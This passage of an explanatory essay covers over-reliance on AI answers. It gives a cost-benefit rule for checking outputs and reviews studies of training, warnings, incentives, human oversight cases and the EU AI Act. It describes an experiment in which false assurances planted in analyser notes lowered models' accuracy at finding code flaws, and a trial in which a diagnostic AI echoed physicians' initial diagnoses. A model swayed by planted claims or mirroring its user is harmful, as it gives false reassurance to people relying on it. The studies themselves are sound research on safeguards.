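The lower ratio is no improvement for someone who needs dependable results. If a system's 50% horizon is 16 hours, a ratio of 0.32 gives an 80% horizon of about five hours, and a ratio of 0.2 gives about three. A low ratio means the system fails at more short tasks and succeeds at more long ones, so task length predicts success less well. By this measure people would be the most uneven of all, but the human figure presumably pools people with different skills, which would spread out the results even if each person were quite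 predictable.

More importantly, the ratio has stayed the same. If it was 0.2 for both GPT-4 and Mythos, the 80% horizon must also have grown about 240-fold, from under a minute to about three hours, so reliability on any given task has risen greatly. But the 80% horizon on these tasks has been about a fifth of the 50% horizon in every generation since GPT-4, and nothing else in the record is as close to constant. This ratio differs from the constant in premise 1, because a task that takes a programmer three hours is hardly elementary.

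Factual recall gives a similar impression. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the best model on a test of knowledge and hallucination scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The score depends on how obscure the questions are, so it doesn't measure how often the model will be wrong about everyday facts. It does show that the companies whose models score highest on abstract games have not yet solved the older problem of false statements. Brittlebench likewise found that typos made even strong models less accurate.

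### Which conclusion the record supports

Models have overcome some particular failures. They now get the original car wash question right, solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and play games that their predecessors failed at a few months earlier.

The argument moderately supports a claim about kinds of failure, if the claim is limited to the systems people have used so far. Up to late 2026, models that had mastered one set of examples often failed on the next set of the same kind, and Tsiokos's experiments suggest one way this could happen even when a model isn't missing any facts. But failures within a kind also became rarer, sometimes very quickly, and Astra did well on two tests where humans had seemed to have a lasting advantage. Premise 3 is the weak step because nobody has shown that training leaves the cause of these failures in place, and even the researchers who defend premise 2 mostly expect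 a different training method to remove it.

No evidence establishes that some failure will always remain, though some may well remain in the next few generations of models. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate. They say it is unclear how far improvements will extend to areas where training data is scarce and performance is hard to assess. If the gap lasts, it will probably last longest in those areas, where people will also find it hardest to notice.

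## Appropriate reliance: when to check, and what helps people do it

Someone who can't tell where a chatbot will fail could check every answer, but then she might as well do much of the work herself. Accepting an answer unchecked can be reasonable even if the answer turns out to be wrong, just as it's reasonable to leave an umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 2% chance of rain, even if it then rains. But passing on a chatbot's drug dose without looking it up is careless, even if the dose is right.

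Reliance is clearly a mistake when a person disregards good evidence they already have against the answer, as Skitka's students would have done if they had seen a normal gauge and obeyed the aid anyway. It is also a mistake when the person skips a check that would have been worth the effort, which takes some arithmetic to determine.

### What a check is worth

The value of a check depends on four quantities:

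- *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that checking finds the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong answer gets through.
- *c* is the cost of checking.

A check prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a small firm uses a chatbot to fill in customs forms. A wrong form costs $500, checking a form takes $10 of an employee's time, and she catches 80% of the errors. If 6% of the forms are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.06 × 0.8 × $500 = $24, so she should check. If only 1% are wrong, it saves $4 and she shouldn't. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%.

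The rule assumes that she never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If she wrongly changes 3% of the correct forms, and each of these mistakes also costs $500, she loses an average of $14.10 per form at the 6% error rate. The benefit of a check then falls from $24 to $9.90, which is less than the check costs.

The value of *d* depends on what she checks against. If asking the same chatbot whether it is sure exposes one error in ten, the check saves only $3 on average at a 6% error rate. Looking at the customs authority's own tables might expose nearly every error. When no available check would find the error, *d* is zero and the rule gives no reason to check, however large the loss. She then has to decide whether to use the answer at all.

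### Errors that cluster

The chance of error is rarely the same for every answer. Suppose that 95% of the firm's forms are routine and the chatbot gets only 0.5% of those wrong, but it gets 20% of the other forms wrong. Its average error rate is then

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%

At that rate a check saves an average of $5.90, so an employee who knows only the average won't check anything. But a check on one of the risky forms saves $80, and a check on a routine one saves $2. These are the costs for every 100 forms:

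| Forms checked | Cost of checks | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $737.50 | $737.50 |
| All 100 | $1,000 | $147.50 | $1,147.50 |
| The five risky ones | $50 | $337.50 | $387.50 |
| Five at random | $50 | $708.00 | $758.00 |

An accuracy of 98.5% is therefore a poor reason to stop checking if the errors cluster. But checking every form would cost more than the errors do. The employee has to know which five forms to check, which is difficult because AI systems have uneven abilities. If she picks the forms she would find hardest herself, she may do no better than picking at random, since ChatGPT missed about the same share of mathematics questions regardless of how difficult they were for people.

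Random checks can still save money in the long run, because they may reveal where the errors cluster. At these rates, she would need about 85 random checks to find one error, at a net cost of roughly $350. Targeting the risky forms saves $350 on every 100, so a firm that files thousands of forms could recover the cost of the search, but someone who asks a chatbot one question about a visa could not.

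Others could help people by providing better information about *p*, making the check easier, or giving them a reason to care more about the loss. Researchers have tried all three, with mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative effect and six in which it had no explicit effect.

### Teaching people about the bias

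Skitka compared three kinds of training in her study of one-person and two-person crews. She told some crews that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group was also told to check, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

Crews taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by crews told only that they could check. Crews ordered to check but not taught about the errors averaged 3.31. Skitka reports that the teaching worked significantly better than the order alone, but this is doubtful. With 32 crews in each group and scores as spread out as hers, a difference of 0.72 could easily be chance.

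None of the training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a directive reminds trained students to check the gauge, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. The "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect on either kind of error. It appeared with both right and wrong directives, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits Skitka's result if "prevented" means eliminated, because even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directives. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic as practical advice. A short lesson that removes a third of commission errors is worth giving, though Skitka tested her students soon afterwards and didn't measure how long the benefit lasted.

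### Warnings that vary with the case

A warning is more useful if it appears mainly when something is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning on 72 physicians who had already been trained to use AI. As in their earlier trial, they used six fictitious patients and planted serious errors in three of the chatbot's recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case. According to the trial's registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example,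 if ChatGPT's accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the signal would be red.

The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, and the published summary doesn't separate the three with planted errors from the other three. If the warnings helped only where there was an error, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the physicians may also have done better on the cases without errors, perhaps because a favourable colour encouraged them to accept good advice. The same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the colours, so the trial can't separate their effects.

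A more serious doubt is whether the signals would work on ChatGPT's own errors. People had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the models were tested on mistakes that they might never have made themselves. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, GPT-5.1 may well rate it highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The signal would then be orange or green when the physician most needs a warning.

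### Paying for accuracy

A person who bears none of the cost of an error has little reason to spend time on a check. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore paid some participants in their film quiz 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" cost nothing. The first four columns of figures are for people who had the chatbot's advice:

| Experiment | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Right, no money at stake | Right, money at stake | Declined, money at stake but no chatbot |
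|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| Study 3 | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% | 41% |
| Study 4 | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 39% |

The money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on fewer of the six questions (4.93 instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3) and got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the stakes appeared before each question, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without a chatbot. In Study 3, people with the chatbot were wrong about 76% of the time, so they lost an average of six cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent.

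These participants probably did care about the money. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays whenever a person is more than 50% sure. In Study 2, people with both the chatbot and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but only 17% of their answers were right. An incentive can make someone care about *L* without correcting a mistaken belief about *p*.

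Feedback can correct that belief, and it probably helped Shaw and Nave's rewarded participants reject more of the chatbot's faulty answers. The form of the reward also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, while static ones led people to pursue the reward in ways that hurt performance.

### Answering before seeing the advice

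Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer. In the best-known version, people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This gives them something to compare the machine's answer with, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which it reduced over-reliance.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's diagnoses before or after giving their own. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. In both groups, the system then set out where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

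Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's diagnoses and 82% afterward. Those who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw them first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This doesn't show that cognitive forcing fails to prevent over-reliance. The AI scored about 87% on its own, so any procedure that led physicians to defer to it more would tend to raise their scores. Nobody planted errors in its output. With a less accurate AI, the order that encourages deference could easily have led to lower scores than the other order. Committing to an answer first may protect people from bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice. If so, the best order depends on how often the aid is better than its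 user.

The trial also showed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. When physicians answered first, the AI could read their answers before it gave its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had gone first. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake gives her false reassurance. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI produce its diagnoses from the case notes alone and showing them only after the physician has answered.

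### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations often fail as a safeguard because people read them as reasons to believe the answer. But Liu and Gao cite a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. The checking rule explains this result. At a 1% error rate, a check on a customs form saves $4 and costs $10, so it isn't worthwhile. If the chatbot cites the exact line of the tariff table it used, and looking at that line costs only $2, the check becomes worthwhile.

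An explanation helps people check an AI system's answer only if it contains something they can test against another source or work through themselves, such as a quotation with a page number or a calculation. A paragraph on why the answer is sensible takes time to read and gives them nothing to check.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and can therefore give users unjustified confidence. This matters a great deal to someone trying to predict the model's next mistake, but less to someone checking a single answer, because a correct calculation proves the result no matter how the model reached it.

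### When an organisation puts a person in charge

Organisations often guard against machine errors by requiring a person to supervise the system or approve its output, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue from three case studies that this arrangement can't prevent all accidents.

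Their first case is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. In the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. By 2024, US regulators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla provided no training, and four months later regulators opened an investigation into whether the update worked.

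The report's aviation cases show that better training doesn't remove the problem. Airbus designs its aircraft to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing's aircraft warn pilots but let them override the limits. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have also failed. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on an Air France Airbus, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft amid confusing alerts. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after Boeing had added stabilising software without explaining it properly to pilots. When the software activated by mistake, the pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed they would in its safety analysis.

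The Boeing crashes are better evidence of a design error than of automation bias, since the pilots barely knew about the software and so had not put too much trust in it. The designers counted on pilots to catch the machine's failures without making sure that they could. In terms of the checking rule, the designers assumed that *d* was high.

The report's last case compares two similar missile defence systems. The US Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of practice in making judgments. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the attack. The US Navy gave its AEGIS crews more responsibility for decisions and taught them that parts of the system could fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly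 300 people. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time. They mistook the airliner for a fighter and reported that it was descending, although AEGIS correctly showed it climbing.

Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand about a system, consistent design, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. These seem sensible, but case studies of disasters can't show how well they work. Nobody has counted the times a Patriot operator or an AEGIS crew stopped a wrong attack. The cases do show that a reviewer needs time, information and authority to be useful. If an organisation gives her ten seconds per case, it still pays for the review, but she may catch almost no errors.

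### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. These overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

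The requirement isn't in force yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Skitka's results suggest that awareness alone may reduce commission errors but not omission errors. The power to override a system is also of little use to someone who has no time to form her own view. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 goes further and generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation matters, since Skitka's two-person crews, whose members shared one aid, did no better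 than students working alone. Two officers who each compare the photographs without seeing the system's score would be a better safeguard than two who both start from its answer.

### Can another model do the checking?

Checks by a second AI model are attractive because they cost only a few cents for each of the firm's customs forms. At a 6% error rate, a model that finds only one error in five still saves an average of $6 per form. But models can also rely too much on a machine's output.

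Liu and Gao tested this with models that looked for security flaws in computer code. They used 916 pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), one flawed and one repaired. With each function, the model could receive notes in the style of a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing one was missing. The model could refute any false note by reading the code.

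False assurances lowered accuracy the most. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Of seven other models tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. When the notes falsely claimed that repaired functions lacked a safety check, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of them, compared with 67% when the notes were true. The false alarm led the model to look for the safety check and find it.

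This resembles people's omission errors, because an assurance that all is well gives neither a person nor a model a reason to look further. But people and models responded differently to false alarms. Nearly all of the airline pilots who received a false fire message shut down an engine, whereas the models tended to check the alarm and reject it. The models could see the whole function and had no emergency to deal with, so the comparison doesn't show that they are generally better at resisting false alarms.

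Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of functions but not in a second set. A separate checking step worked better. The researchers had a model compare each assurance with the code in a separate call, then showed the refuted assurances to the model judging the function. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false and did not lower it when they were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

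A model can therefore do some of the checking if it has something independent to check against, as it did here with the code. The result gives less reason to rely on a second model to check a chatbot's answer about a tropical fever, because both models may have learned from much the same text. If 6% of the answers are wrong and the second model shares half of those mistakes, it can catch at most the other 3%.

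A second model could also make things worse if it makes people check less carefully. Suppose six forms in 100 are wrong, and a careful employee catches 80% of the errors on her own. An average of 1.2 wrong forms get through. The firm then adds a model that catches half of the errors before she sees them and marks the remaining forms as verified. If the mark makes her less careful, so that she catches only half of the remaining errors, 1.5 wrong forms get through. The firm would do better to use the model to flag doubtful forms for her to check, and to leave the others unmarked.
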